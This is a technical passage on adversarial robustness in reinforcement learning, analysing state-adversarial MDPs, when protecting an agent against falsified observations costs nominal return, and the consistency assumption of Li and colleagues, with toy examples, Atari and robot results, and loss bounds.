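The agents with memory scored higher on all four robots, with and without an attack. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. For HalfCheetah under attack, for example, the standard deviations were 2097 without memory and 1488 with it. Memory alone did not make agents robust. When Zhang and colleagues trained LSTM agents without an attacker, the strongest attacks reduced the agents' scores to between −886 and 1259.

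### Computing the best policy with memory

To compute the policy, which existence proofs do not provide, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable game, in which the attacker sees everything and the agent sees only its readings and its own actions. Horák and colleagues had published a solver for such games in 2023, but it requires both players to move at the same time. In an SA-MDP, the attacker first chooses a reading, and the agent then acts on it.

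The conversion splits every step into two half-steps. In the first, the attacker chooses the reading while the agent has only a dummy move. In the second, the agent chooses its action while the attacker has only a dummy move. Each half-step has a discount factor of √γ, so that two of them discount by γ. The reward of step t arrives in the half-step numbered 2t + 1, and dividing it by √γ keeps the return the same:

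$$(\sqrt{\gamma})^{\,2t+1}\cdot\frac{R(s_t,a_t)}{\sqrt{\gamma}} = \gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)$$

Every strategy in one game then corresponds to exactly one in the other, with the same return. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best worst-case return and narrows the gap until it is below a chosen tolerance. The resulting policy guarantees the agent at least the lower bound against any attacker, including one with memory.

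The solver's running time grows quickly with the number of steps because the number of possible histories also grows quickly. On randomly generated games with four actions, adding two steps made the solver 20 to 30 times slower. Games of eight steps took 52 seconds on average, while a ten-step game with 3.1 million states took about 2200 seconds.

The largest realistic test was Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The agent made twelve decisions, each lasting 30 frames. With the game's default start, Kaplowitz and colleagues found that the traffic was predictable enough for a fixed sequence of moves to earn the best possible return without using the screen. Attacks on the observations could not affect this plan, so the attack loss and the nominal cost were both zero.

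To make the observations matter, they let the game run for a random time before the agent took over, and used two of the resulting states as equally likely starts. The two screens differed by 486.7 in Euclidean distance over all pixels, and the attacker had a budget of 500, so it could show either screen in place of the other. Spread evenly over the screen, this budget changes each pixel by less than three grey levels.

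| Setting | Return | Difference from no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 | |
| Attacker, both sides with memory | 0.817 | 0.040 |
| Attacker, neither side with memory (approximate) | 0.759 | 0.098 |

The agent loses about 5 per cent of its return to the attacker when both have memory, compared with about 11 per cent when neither does. Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the agent's ability to detect manipulation from its history.

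These differences measure attack loss, which is an upper limit on the loss of nominal return because the attacker may show the true screen. For an agent with memory, full protection in this version of Freeway therefore lowers nominal return by at most 0.040, and possibly not at all.

### Hard to compute does not mean costly

The NP-hardness result of McMahan and colleagues holds even if neither side has memory. Their proof starts with a POMDP in which each state s always produces the same observation o(s). Any POMDP can be rewritten in this form without growing too much. If B(s) contains only o(s), the attacker has no choice, and the best defence is the best policy for the POMDP. A fast method for finding the best defence would therefore also solve POMDPs quickly.

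In this construction the attacker usually cannot show the agent the true state, whereas an ordinary ε-ball always includes it. The difficulty remains even if the true state is allowed. Let B(s) contain every state that produces the same observation as s, including s itself. The agent can respond the same way to every state in B(s), so the attacker's choice among them has no effect. The attacker can also show the same state from B(s) every time, so the agent learns only the observation. The best worst-case return is therefore again the best return in the POMDP.

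McMahan and colleagues also identify problems they can solve in polynomial time. The attacker may change the true state, the agent's action or its reward, but the agent must see the true state. The attacker and agent take turns, each seeing the other's moves, and the agent can choose its action separately for each state. If the attacker only wants to harm the agent, they can quickly compute a best defence that uses no memory. If the episode has a fixed length, the attacker may have other aims, and they can find the best defence by working backwards from the last step. Neither case allows the false observations that define an SA-MDP.

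The difficulty of finding a defence is a poor indicator of how much nominal return it gives up. In one experiment, McMahan and colleagues had an agent cross a ten-by-ten grid while avoiding lava, and the attacker could interfere only in two unguarded regions. The first optimal policy they computed earned 3 without an attack and −100 when the attacker falsified the agent's position. Their defence took a path between the two regions and still earned 3 under the strongest attack, so it gave up no nominal return.

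The best defence can leave nominal return unchanged even when it is NP-hard to find. In the construction from POMDPs, suppose that every observation o(s) is a position the agent never truly occupies, like the traffic island on the road. The agent can then follow the Bellman optimal policy on genuine readings and use its POMDP policy only on readings that occur under attack. The POMDP policy may be extremely hard to compute, but it doesn't affect nominal return because the agent never uses it without an attack. On the road with a two-metre budget, by contrast, the best defence is easy to find because the car only has to ignore its sensor, but doing so halves the nominal return.

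## When one policy is optimal with and without an attacker

In the three-state example, the attacker could ruin the Bellman optimal policy by making states that needed different actions look the same. In 2024, Li and colleagues proved that when the attacker cannot do this, the Bellman optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy, so full protection does not reduce nominal return. The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on this assumption about the attacker.

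### The assumption and its replacement

Write A*(s) for the set of optimal actions in state s, meaning those with the highest Q*. Usually it contains one action, but it contains several if they tie. The intrinsic neighbourhood of s consists of the permitted observations that, read as states, have the same optimal actions as s:

$$B^{*}(s) = \{\hat{s} \in B(s) : A^{*}(\hat{s}) = A^{*}(s)\}$$

The consistency assumption is that B(s) = B*(s) for every state s. It concerns the exact Q*, which a trained network only estimates. The assumption can therefore still hold when an attack changes a network's action, because the network's estimate may be wrong for the falsified observation.

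In the extended 2025 version, Li and colleagues replaced the assumption with a new model, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), which is an SA-MDP whose attacker may show only observations in B*(s). The new definition covers perturbation sets of any shape, while the 2024 paper stated the assumption for ε-balls. Deleting the observations outside B*(s) turns any SA-MDP into an ISA-MDP.

The theorem and the steps of its proof stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, except that the 2025 proof uses the definition of the ISA-MDP in place of the consistency assumption. If the assumption holds, the original problem and its intrinsic counterpart are identical. Otherwise, the counterpart has a weaker attacker, and a guarantee proved for the counterpart does not carry over to the original problem.

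In the three-state example, B*(S1) contains only S1, and B*(S2) and B*(S3) contain only S2 and S3. The Bellman optimal policy therefore keeps its full return of 100 against the intrinsic attacker, whereas the original attacker reduced it to zero.

### Why the optimal policy loses nothing

Suppose the assumption holds and the agent follows the Bellman optimal policy. In true state s, the attacker shows the agent a state ŝ from B(s), and the agent takes an action that is optimal in ŝ. Since ŝ and s have the same optimal actions, this action is also optimal in s. The agent therefore acts optimally at every step, whatever the attacker does, so its worst-case return from s is V*(s), the best nominal return from s.

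In this case, the Bellman optimal policy earns V*(s) from every state s, even under attack. No policy can have a higher worst-case return, because a policy and an attacker together amount to a way of choosing actions in the ordinary MDP, and no way of choosing them, even with memory, earns more than V*(s). The attack loss and the nominal cost are therefore both zero for every start distribution.

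In the proof by Li and colleagues, the agent takes the same action on ŝ as on s. If two actions tie for best, a Bellman optimal policy might instead take one on s and the other on ŝ. The result still holds under the assumption, because both actions are optimal in both states.

The same reasoning gives the price of an attack when the assumption fails. Let J(π, ν, s) be the return of policy π from s against attacker ν. Then

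$$V^{*}(s) - J(\pi,\nu,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big(V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

Each bracket is the loss from one action, assuming optimal play afterwards, and is zero if the action is optimal. The formula follows from replacing Q*(s_t, a_t) with the expected reward plus γV*(s_{t+1}) and adding up the terms, because every V* except the first cancels. Li and colleagues obtain an equivalent sum by inverting a linear operator. The formula accounts for the loss of 100 in the three-state example.

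### An equation for the robust values

The ordinary Bellman equation assumes that the agent will see the next state correctly. Li and colleagues also wrote down an equation for an agent that won't. They define the consistent adversarial robust operator, which turns one table of action values Q into another:

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\text{car}}Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s')} Q\big(s', g_Q(\hat{s})\big), \qquad g_Q(\hat{s}) = \arg\max_{b} Q(\hat{s},b)$$

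When the agent reads the state as ŝ, it takes the action that looks best there, g_Q(ŝ). The formula uses the value of that action in the true next state s′, and the attacker picks the ŝ that makes this value lowest. The two therefore optimise different quantities, since the agent maximises value in ŝ rather than in s′.

Under the consistency assumption, Q* is a fixed point of the operator, meaning that the operator leaves it unchanged. Whichever ŝ the attacker picks, the action with the highest Q* value at ŝ is also optimal in s′, so its value in s′ is max Q*(s′, b). The minimum over ŝ therefore has no effect, and the right-hand side is that of the ordinary Bellman equation, which Q* satisfies.

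The ordinary Bellman operator is also a contraction. Applying it to two tables shrinks the largest difference between them by a factor of at least γ. It follows that the operator has exactly one fixed point and that repeated application leads there from any starting table. The robust operator is not a contraction, since a tiny change in Q can switch which action looks best on some reading, and that action may be worth far less in the true state. (The counterexample that Li and colleagues give needs a small repair. They put the next state at −ε/2, from where the attacker can reach a reading that removes the difference between their two tables. At −3ε/4 the argument works.)

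The consequences can be serious even when the assumption holds. Suppose a fruit-picking robot is either in an orchard or on the path to it, and the attacker can make each place look like the other. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Place | Action | Reward | What happens next | Q* | Second solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | work | 1 | stays in the orchard | 10 | 1 |
| Orchard | quit | 0 | episode ends | 0 | 0 |
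| Path | work | 0 | goes to the orchard | 9 | 0 |
| Path | quit | 0.5 | episode ends | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Working is the only optimal action in both places, so the consistency assumption holds, and a robot that always works loses nothing to the attacker. But the last column is also a fixed point. It describes a robot that works when it sees the orchard and quits when it sees the path. An attacker would show this robot the path as soon as it reached the orchard, and it would quit with nothing. Going to the orchard is then worthless, so quitting on the path looks right.

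An algorithm could easily find the wrong solution. If it starts with a table of zeros, one application of the robust operator gives the last column, and further applications change nothing. The ordinary Bellman operator converges to Q* from the same table.

Li and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that, in an ISA-MDP whose rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state, repeated application brings Q to within

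$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon L}{1-\gamma}$$

of Q*, where L measures how quickly rewards and transitions vary. For the robot, with the two places one unit apart and ε = 1, this bound is at least 18. No return in the example exceeds 10, so the bound permits the wrong solution.

The theorem about the optimal policy still holds, because its proof does not depend on reaching Q* by iterating the operator. But an algorithm can solve the robust equation exactly and still return a fragile policy. Li and colleagues' training method, CAR-DQN, is designed to solve the ordinary Bellman equation instead.

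### The exact condition

The consistency assumption compares each observation with the true state. But the agent doesn't know the true state, so what matters is whether one action suits every state that could lie behind the observation. For each observation ŝ, list the true states in which the attacker could show it. One policy has a worst-case return of V*(s) from every state s exactly when the states on each list share at least one optimal action:

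$$\bigcap_{s:\, \hat{s} \in B(s)} A^{*}(s) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every observation } \hat{s} \text{ the attacker can show}$$

The condition is sufficient because the agent can respond to each observation with one of the shared actions, which is optimal whichever state on the list is the true one. The agent therefore never takes a suboptimal action, so the formula for the loss from an attack gives zero.

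For the other direction, suppose a policy has no loss from any state. Take an observation ŝ and any state s on its list. When an episode starts in s, the attacker can show ŝ. The agent then earns at most the average of Q*(s, a) over the actions it might take. Because the policy has no loss, this average must equal V*(s), which happens only if all those actions are optimal in s. This holds for every s on the list, so any action the agent might take on ŝ is optimal in all of those states.

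This second argument uses only the first step of an episode, when the agent has nothing to remember, so the condition is also necessary for an agent with memory. Randomising does not remove this requirement, since every action the agent might choose has to be optimal.

The consistency assumption implies the condition, because it gives every state on the list for ŝ the same optimal actions as ŝ. But the assumption is stronger than necessary, since the states only need one optimal action in common. In the road example with a budget of one metre, suppose the car can only be at position 0 or on the traffic island at position 1. Turning left is the only optimal action at position 0, while both turns are optimal on the island because both earn nothing. The sets of optimal actions differ, so the assumption fails, but a car that always turns left loses no return.

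The choice between tied actions affects robustness here. A car that turned right whenever it read 1 would also be Bellman optimal, since right is as good as left on the island. But an attacker could show it 1 at position 0 and make it lose the whole reward. When the sets of optimal actions overlap but are not identical, one Bellman optimal policy may be fully robust while another is not.

It is not enough for every observation to share an optimal action with the true state. The full road, with its exit at position 2, is a counterexample, with an attack loss of 1/2. Position 1 shares "left" with position 0 and "right" with position 2, so with a one-metre budget every permitted reading shares an optimal action with the true position. However, a reading of 1 can come from any of the three positions, and no turn is optimal in all of them.

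### A corridor and a fork

In a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, an agent can move left or right. It earns a reward of 1 by leaving through the exit beyond cell 5, which ends the episode. Moving right is the only optimal action in every cell, so an attacker can't reduce the agent's return by showing it the wrong cell. This is a weak form of robustness because the agent doesn't need to observe its position.

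Now add a second corridor further along the same line, with cells 11 to 15 and an exit on the left, before cell 11. The agent has to know which corridor it is in, but it still doesn't need to know the cell. If the attacker can show only real cells, it has to shift the reading by at least six cells to make the agent mistake one corridor for the other, because the nearest cells with different optimal actions are 5 and 11. With any smaller budget, the consistency assumption holds and the Bellman optimal policy loses nothing.

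If the sensor can also show the numbers in between, the attacker needs a budget of only three to show 8 in both cell 5 and cell 11, and no move is optimal in both. The consistency assumption does not cover this case, because there is no cell 8 and so no Q* for it. The exact condition still applies, since it uses only the optimal actions of the true states. In general, if any reading is possible, states that need different actions must be more than 2ε apart for one policy to be optimal with and without an attacker.

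An attacker can do more harm at a fork. Suppose the agent must walk forward through cells 1 and 2, then turn in cell 3 to reach an exit worth 1. If it turns in cell 1 or 2, or walks forward in cell 3, it hits a wall and stays where it is. The attacker can shift the agent's reading of its position by one cell.

| Reading | Cells it could stand for | Optimal actions there | Shared action |
|---|---|---|---|
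| 1 | 1, 2 | forward, forward | forward |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | forward, forward, turn | none |
| 3 | 2, 3 | forward, turn | none |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the best nominal return from cell 2 is 0.9. An attacker can reduce the Bellman optimal policy's return to zero by showing the agent 3 whenever it is in cell 2, so that it keeps turning into the wall. The first wrong turn delays the exit by a step and lowers the return by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. Each later wrong turn lowers it by 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the losses add up to 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the whole return.

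Another policy can limit the damage. If an agent without memory walks forward with probability p on readings 2 and 3, and always on reading 1, its worst-case return from cell 2 is

$$\frac{\gamma\,p(1-p)}{1-\gamma+\gamma^{2}\,p(1-p)}$$

This peaks at about 0.744 when p = 1/2, so the attack loss from cell 2 is about 0.156. An agent that remembers its steps and knows that it starts in cell 2 can avoid any loss by walking forward once and then turning. The exact condition rules out a single policy that loses nothing from every cell, but not a separate plan for each known start.

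### How the theorem fits with the non-existence result

Zhang and colleagues proved that an optimal robust policy may not exist. Li and colleagues proved that one exists, but for a different attacker, so the results are compatible. The three-state example violates the exact condition because every reading could come from any of the three states, and no single action is optimal in all three.

The exact condition also gives a shorter proof that memory doesn't help there. An agent with memory that knows its starting state can guarantee 100 from each of the three states, which equals the best nominal return. A policy that was best from every state would therefore have to lose nothing from any of them. But if the attacker first shows the agent S1, the agent's first action would have to be A2 in case the true state is S1 and A1 in case it is S3, so no such policy exists. In their proof, Kaplowitz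 and colleagues have to follow the agent until the first time it might play A2.

An optimal robust policy can exist even when the condition is violated. Suppose a robot without memory sorts parcels, and each parcel is light or heavy with equal probability, whatever the robot did before. Sending a light parcel left earns a reward of 1, sending a heavy one right earns 2, and any other choice earns nothing. The attacker can make either kind look like the other, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

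| First parcel | Best nominal return | Best worst-case return | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 14.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Heavy | 15.5 | 11 | 4.5 |

Sending everything right gives the best worst-case return in both rows. Even when the first parcel is light, the heavy parcels still to come outweigh the 1 that the robot gives up. An optimal robust policy therefore exists, but it is not the Bellman optimal policy. It is also the only fully protected policy, because an attacker could exploit any chance of sending a parcel left. Its return is no higher on days without an attack. On the road with a one-metre budget, by contrast, protection did not lower nominal return, but no optimal robust policy existed. The consistency assumption makes the attacker harmless, so an optimal robust policy exists and protection does not lower nominal return.

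### How much the assumption carries

Taken literally, the consistency assumption is very strong. Suppose the states fill an unbroken region and the attacker can show the agent any state within ε of the true one. Steps shorter than ε then connect any two states, and the assumption requires the set of optimal actions to stay the same at each step. The set must therefore be the same everywhere, and an optimal agent could ignore its observations, as in the single corridor. Under this assumption, an agent can need its observations only if gaps wider than ε separate the states that require different actions.

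The exact condition also allows the best action to change across a band of states where the old and new actions are both optimal, provided the band is wide enough that no observation could come from states on both sides of it.

The ISA-MDP avoids this consequence by restricting the attacker. Near a boundary between two actions, its attacker may shift the observation along the boundary or away from it, but not across it. A real attacker with a budget of ε, or a measurement error of that size, could shift the observation across the boundary. The restriction also depends on Q*, which the agent's designer usually doesn't know.

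Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may seem implausible and defend it on practical grounds. They show attacked images from the Atari games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the network changes its action, although the positions of the ball, cars or trucks still require the same one. These images support the claim that many failures are errors by the network. Showing that robustness doesn't reduce nominal return would also require checking that no attacked image could come from a different situation that needs another action. This is plausible for many frames when the attacker can change each pixel by at most one grey level, but a handful of examples can't establish it for all of them.

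In the 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues call the difference between the ISA-MDP and the SA-MDP "negligible" because they consider exceptions rare. In a later study of four simulated robots, they extend the conclusion to "most practical tasks".

Rare exceptions can still cause a large loss. If the corridor before the fork has 999 cells instead of two, only its last cell and the fork violate the consistency assumption, which is 0.2 per cent of all cells. But the agent has to pass through both to reach the exit, and the attacker can keep an agent that follows the Bellman optimal policy there forever. The policy's worst-case return is therefore zero from all 1,000 cells. By the formula for the loss under attack, the loss depends on how often the agent is in a state where the attacker can force a mistake and on how much each mistake reduces the return, and the share of states that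 violate the assumption determines neither.

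## How often perturbations confuse states that need different actions

Under the consistency assumption, robustness does not reduce nominal return. Li and colleagues concede that some states violate the assumption but argue that, in complex tasks, these states are too rare to matter. They support this with a theorem about where such states lie, an estimate of their total volume and a set of attacked images.

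### Where the exceptional states lie

Call a state exceptional if the attacker can show the agent another state with a different set of optimal actions. Theorem 4.2 in the 2024 paper by Li and colleagues locates these states for an attacker with budget ε. Let T be the set of ties, where two or more actions share the highest Q*. Let J be the set of jumps, where Q* is discontinuous and the optimal action changes. Every exceptional state then lies within ε of a tie or a jump:

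$$E_{\varepsilon} \subseteq (T \cup J) + B_{\varepsilon}$$

This is because the optimal actions must change somewhere on the straight line from an exceptional state to a state within ε that has different optimal actions. If Q* is continuous at the point of change, the old and new best actions are equally good there, so the point is a tie, and if Q* is discontinuous there, the point is a jump.

The walk has to stay inside the state space, but the theorem allows any closed and bounded state space, including one in several pieces, and the theorem can fail there. Suppose a car can be anywhere from 0 to 1 metre along a line, where it should turn left, or from 2 to 3 metres, where it should turn right. This problem has no ties and no jumps, so the theorem implies that no state is exceptional. But an attacker with a budget of 1.5 metres can make the car seem to be on the other piece from half of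 its possible positions.

The theorem is sound on a state space without gaps, and the dispute is about how large the set of exceptional states is. Li and colleagues estimate that its volume is of order ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions, which is practically zero when ε is small and d is in the thousands. The estimate comes from a corollary for continuous Q* with a finite number of ties. In that case, n ties account for at most n balls of radius ε, each with a volume proportional to ε^d.

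The paper's main text applies the estimate to "complicated tasks" in general, without the condition on ties. Its only support for the condition is the remark that the set of ties is close to empty in most practical environments. The extended 2025 version keeps the condition in the corollary and the unconditional estimate in the main text.

The condition is very restrictive. Suppose the state space is a square room, Q* is continuous, and there are finitely many ties. Removing finitely many points from a square leaves it connected, so a path that avoids every tie joins any two of the remaining states. With a continuous Q*, the best action can change only at a tie, so it stays the same along the path. One action is therefore optimal throughout the room, including at the ties, by continuity. The same argument works in any convex region with two or more dimensions. The estimate of ε^d therefore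 applies only to tasks in which the agent could ignore its observations.

### A band instead of a few points

When two regions of the state space need different actions, the states where those actions are equally good normally form a boundary between the regions. Suppose a robot finds a parcel at a random place in a square room one metre wide and must carry it to the left or right wall. The robot earns 1 minus the distance it carries the parcel, in metres. If x is the parcel's initial distance from the left wall, going left earns 1 − x and going right earns x. The two actions earn the same amount along the whole centre line, where x = 1/2.

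With a budget of one centimetre, the exceptional states form a strip two centimetres wide, which covers 2 per cent of the floor. A single tie would produce only a two-centimetre square, which covers 0.04 per cent. Halving the budget would halve the strip's area and reduce the square's to a quarter. If the robot had ten coordinates instead of two, the strip would still take up 2 per cent of the space, but the neighbourhood of a single tie would take up only about 10⁻¹⁷ of it.

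If the perturbation budget ε limits Euclidean distance, the states within ε of a smooth boundary with surface area A fill a volume of about 2εA. Li and colleagues find a band of this order in an example they built for another theorem, where an attacker can mislead the agent in a set of states with measure about 2ε even when the agent's estimate of Q* is almost exact.

The Atari experiments in the 2024 paper use grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, so d = 7,056. Brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change every pixel by up to 1/255. The size of the band depends heavily on which pixels determine the best action. The table compares the band's size under two artificial rules with the estimate for a single tie, each as a share of the volume of all possible images.

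| Where the best action changes | Share of images within the attacker's reach |
|---|---|
| When one particular pixel passes mid-grey | 0.8 per cent |
| When the average brightness of the image passes mid-grey | about 75 per cent |
| Nowhere, with a single tie | less than 10⁻¹⁴⁸⁵⁶ |

The first figure is 2/255. For the second, the attacker can shift an image's average brightness by 1/255, or 0.0039, by changing every pixel in the same direction. The average brightness of an image with random pixels has a standard deviation of 0.0034, so the attacker can push most such images across the boundary. A band can therefore be thin in every pixel and still fill most of the space.

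Neither percentage describes a real game, because almost all of these images are random noise. A game can produce only finitely many screens, which together have zero volume, so the volume of exceptional images doesn't determine how often the agent sees them. The relevant facts are how far apart the game's own screens are and how often the agent sees ones that the attacker can make it confuse.

### When the true states are far apart

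The consistency assumption allows no exceptional states, which is much stricter than allowing a few. Since short steps link all positions in the parcel room, the same actions would have to be optimal at both walls, even if Q* were discontinuous. Allowing exceptions in a strip covering 2 per cent of the room lets the robot have two different destinations instead of one.

A different reading of the assumption avoids this problem. Suppose the true states are images more than 2ε apart. No perturbed image can then lie within ε of two of them, so the agent can identify the true image from each observation and act as if it had seen it. Any policy on the true images then earns the same return with and without an attacker. This satisfies the exact condition for one policy to be optimal in both cases, and it does not require a value of Q* for images that the game never shows.

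Separation is easy to achieve with a budget of one grey level per pixel, because two screens are far enough apart if a single pixel differs by at least three levels. One would expect a difference that large where a car covers the road in one screen but not in the other. If the budget instead limited the total Euclidean distance, an attacker could concentrate the whole perturbation on the few pixels that differ, and might be able to swap the two screens.

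The theorem about ties and jumps does not support this interpretation, because its proof requires a continuous path between states. The distances between screens would have to be measured in the game itself.

Separating the images also does not guarantee that each one identifies the state of the game. The agents in the 2024 experiments act on single frames, without the usual stack of recent frames that would show movement. In Pong, a ball moving left and a ball moving right can produce the same frame but need different actions. This ambiguity limits the agent's return even without an attacker. If the frames are far enough apart, an attacker cannot make it worse, so the lost return is not due to robustness.

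The separated reading does not fit robots whose states are joint angles and velocities, because these can vary continuously. Li and colleagues use budgets between 0.05 and 0.15 in each coordinate for four simulated robots. Their theory also assumes a finite set of actions, but these robots choose from a continuous range, so every state can be exceptional. Suppose an agent observes a number s and earns −(a − s)² for action a. The best action is a = s, so even the smallest shift in the observation changes which action appears best. But an observation error of at most ε lowers the reward by at most ε² per step. With ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss is at most 1, provided that the agent's actions do not affect future values of s.

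### What the attacked images can establish

The attacked frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner are poor evidence about how often an attacker could make one real situation look like another, because the attacks were designed to make the network err. Li and colleagues also added arrows to show where the ball, cars or trucks are moving, which gives the reader information that a single frame does not contain. A direct test would be to collect frames from ordinary play and look for pairs that differ by at most two grey levels in every pixel but need different actions.

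Certificates for trained agents provide better evidence. A certificate proves that a network chooses the same action for every permitted perturbation of a given frame. In the tests by Li and colleagues, one Pong agent trained with the earlier method of Zhang and colleagues scored 21, the maximum, and the share of its frames with a certificate rounded to 1.000. An agent that wins every point with actions the attacker cannot change does not need to tell apart frames that the attacker can confuse. For Pong with a budget of one grey level, this is strong evidence that robustness need not lower the score, whatever the volume of the exceptional set. The evidence does not extend to larger budgets or to games without such certificates.

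### Rare states on every route

Exceptional states can be rare but still greatly reduce return, as in the long corridor before the fork. Suppose the robot in the square room must now drive right to reach a docking zone that covers the right half of the floor. Each drive action moves it one centimetre. Docking inside the zone earns 1 and ends the episode, while trying to dock elsewhere does nothing. With a perturbation budget of one centimetre, the exceptional states are again a strip covering 2 per cent of the floor.

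Every route from the left half crosses this strip, and the robot's steps are too short to jump over the part just outside the zone. When the robot arrives there, the attacker shows it a position inside the zone. A robot that follows the Bellman optimal policy then keeps trying to dock without moving, so it earns nothing from any start in the left half of the room.

The robot could protect itself by docking only when its reading is at least one centimetre inside the zone. An attacker could then delay it by at most two steps, which reduces its return by about 2 per cent with a discount factor of 0.99. So the Bellman optimal policy can lose all its return in a task where another policy loses very little.

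Without an attacker, the robot spends at most two or three steps in the strip, but under attack it never leaves. Its ordinary visits are therefore a poor guide to the damage. The loss formula for the Bellman optimal policy makes this explicit when written as an average:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\nu}}\big[\,V^{*}(s) - Q^{*}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here a is the action the agent takes after seeing the false observation, and d_ν(s) is the discounted share of time it spends in state s under attack. If the agent spends a share p of its discounted time under attack in exceptional states, and each mistake there loses at most Δ, the total loss is at most pΔ/(1 − γ). This p can be much larger than both the share of time the agent spends in those states without an attack and the fraction of the state space they make up.

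In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) use the general form of this identity to study trained policies. They also bound how much an attack can change the share of time the agent spends in each state, assuming that both the policy and the dynamics are smooth. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is about 50 times the product of the two smoothness constants and the largest perturbation. Since the change cannot exceed 1, the bound is useful only if that product is below about 0.02. They add that continuous control tasks often violate the assumption of smooth dynamics.

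Volume also doesn't reflect the direction of a perturbation. Chen and colleagues took a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one coordinate of its observation at a time. The policy scored 3548 without error. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle left the score about the same, at 3584, while the same error in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. These results are for a single trained network, so part of the difference may come from the network rather than the task. Chen and colleagues also note that an error matters more when a robot is about to fall than when it is stable.

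### A limit on the loss when Q* is smooth

In the parcel room, a robot that takes the wrong direction near the centre line loses very little, because the two walls are almost equally far away. This idea gives a bound that applies even when the consistency assumption fails. Suppose that Q* changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, for every action:

$$|Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{*}(\hat{s},a)| \le L\,\|s - \hat{s}\|$$

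Let the true state be s, and let the attacker show ŝ, which is at most ε away. The agent takes the action a that is best in ŝ, while some other action a* is best in s. Moving from s to ŝ changes the value of each action by at most Lε, so

$$V^{*}(s) - Q^{*}(s,a) \;\le\; \big[Q^{*}(\hat{s},a^{*}) + L\varepsilon\big] - \big[Q^{*}(\hat{s},a) - L\varepsilon\big] \;\le\; 2L\varepsilon$$

The last step holds because a is at least as good as a* in ŝ. Each action therefore costs at most 2Lε, and adding up the discounted losses gives

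$$V^{*}(s) - W(\pi^{*},s) \;\le\; \frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where π* is the Bellman optimal policy. The attack loss cannot be larger than this, because the best protected policy does at least as well under attack as π*. The nominal cost cannot be larger either, since an ε-ball contains the true state. When Q* is smooth, both losses therefore shrink to zero with the attacker's budget, even though many states may be exceptional.

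Suppose the parcel robot repeats its task forever, with each new parcel at a random place, and the discount factor is 0.99. The best policy earns 0.75 per parcel on average, so its nominal return is 75. The value of each action changes by 1 per metre, so L = 1. With a perturbation budget of one centimetre, the bound is 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2, or less than 3 per cent of the return. The true average loss is 0.02, because most parcels are far from the centre line and most mistakes near it lose less than the maximum.

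The bound fails when Q* jumps between neighbouring states. Suppose a walker on a ridge two metres wide must take a one-metre step to the left or right each turn. It earns 1 for every step that leaves it on the ridge, and a fall ends the episode. To stay on the ridge, it must step left when it is right of the centre and step right when it is left of the centre. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of stepping left is 100 on the right side and 0 on the left. This value changes by 100 at the centre, however close together the two states are, so no finite L exists.

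If the walker starts five millimetres to the right of the centre, an attacker with a budget of one centimetre can make it step right and fall. A smaller budget only moves the dangerous starts closer to the centre. No policy can protect walkers that start five millimetres to either side, because the attacker can make both appear to be at the centre on the first step. Whatever probabilities the policy uses, at least one of the two walkers falls at least half the time. Memory cannot help because there are no earlier observations on the first step.

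Whether a task has a useful L is therefore more informative than the volume of its exceptional states. A lemma and remark by Li and colleagues provide one way to calculate it. If rewards lie between −M and M and change by at most L_r per unit of distance, and the probabilities of the next state change by at most L_P, then one can take

$$L = L_r + \frac{\gamma M L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

If M, L_r and L_P all equal 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, L is 100 and the bound on the loss is 20,000ε. No policy can lose more than 200 in such a task, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01.

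Deterministic physics is usually not smooth in this sense, although Li and colleagues suggest that tasks governed by physical laws are. They measure the change in the next state by comparing whole probability distributions. If two nearby states lead with certainty to two different next states, the distributions do not overlap. Their difference is then 2, the maximum, however close the next states are, so no finite L_P exists.

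Deterministic tasks need a different calculation. If one step increases the distance between two states by a factor of at most K, and γK is below 1, then L = L_r/(1 − γK) is a valid bound, because the immediate reward contributes L_r and later rewards contribute at most γKL. With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.99, a task with K = 1 again has L = 100. If distances can grow by 2 per cent per step with the same γ, γK exceeds 1 and this calculation gives no bound. A robot losing its balance is an example, since a small difference in posture can decide whether it falls.

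In their study of the tension between optimality and robustness, Li and colleagues point out that smoothness across states helps only against false observations. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and chooses its action before the environment produces a bad next state, so responding similarly to similar states does not protect it.

### The earlier dispute in image classification

Image classification researchers had already debated whether robustness must reduce accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved that it sometimes must. Their example has two equally likely classes, labelled −1 and +1. One feature matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Many other features each depend slightly on the label but mostly on random noise.

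Suppose each of 10,000 faint features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99.8 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change each mean to −0.03 times the label. This attacker cannot disguise the reliable feature, because its two values, −1 and +1, are too far apart.

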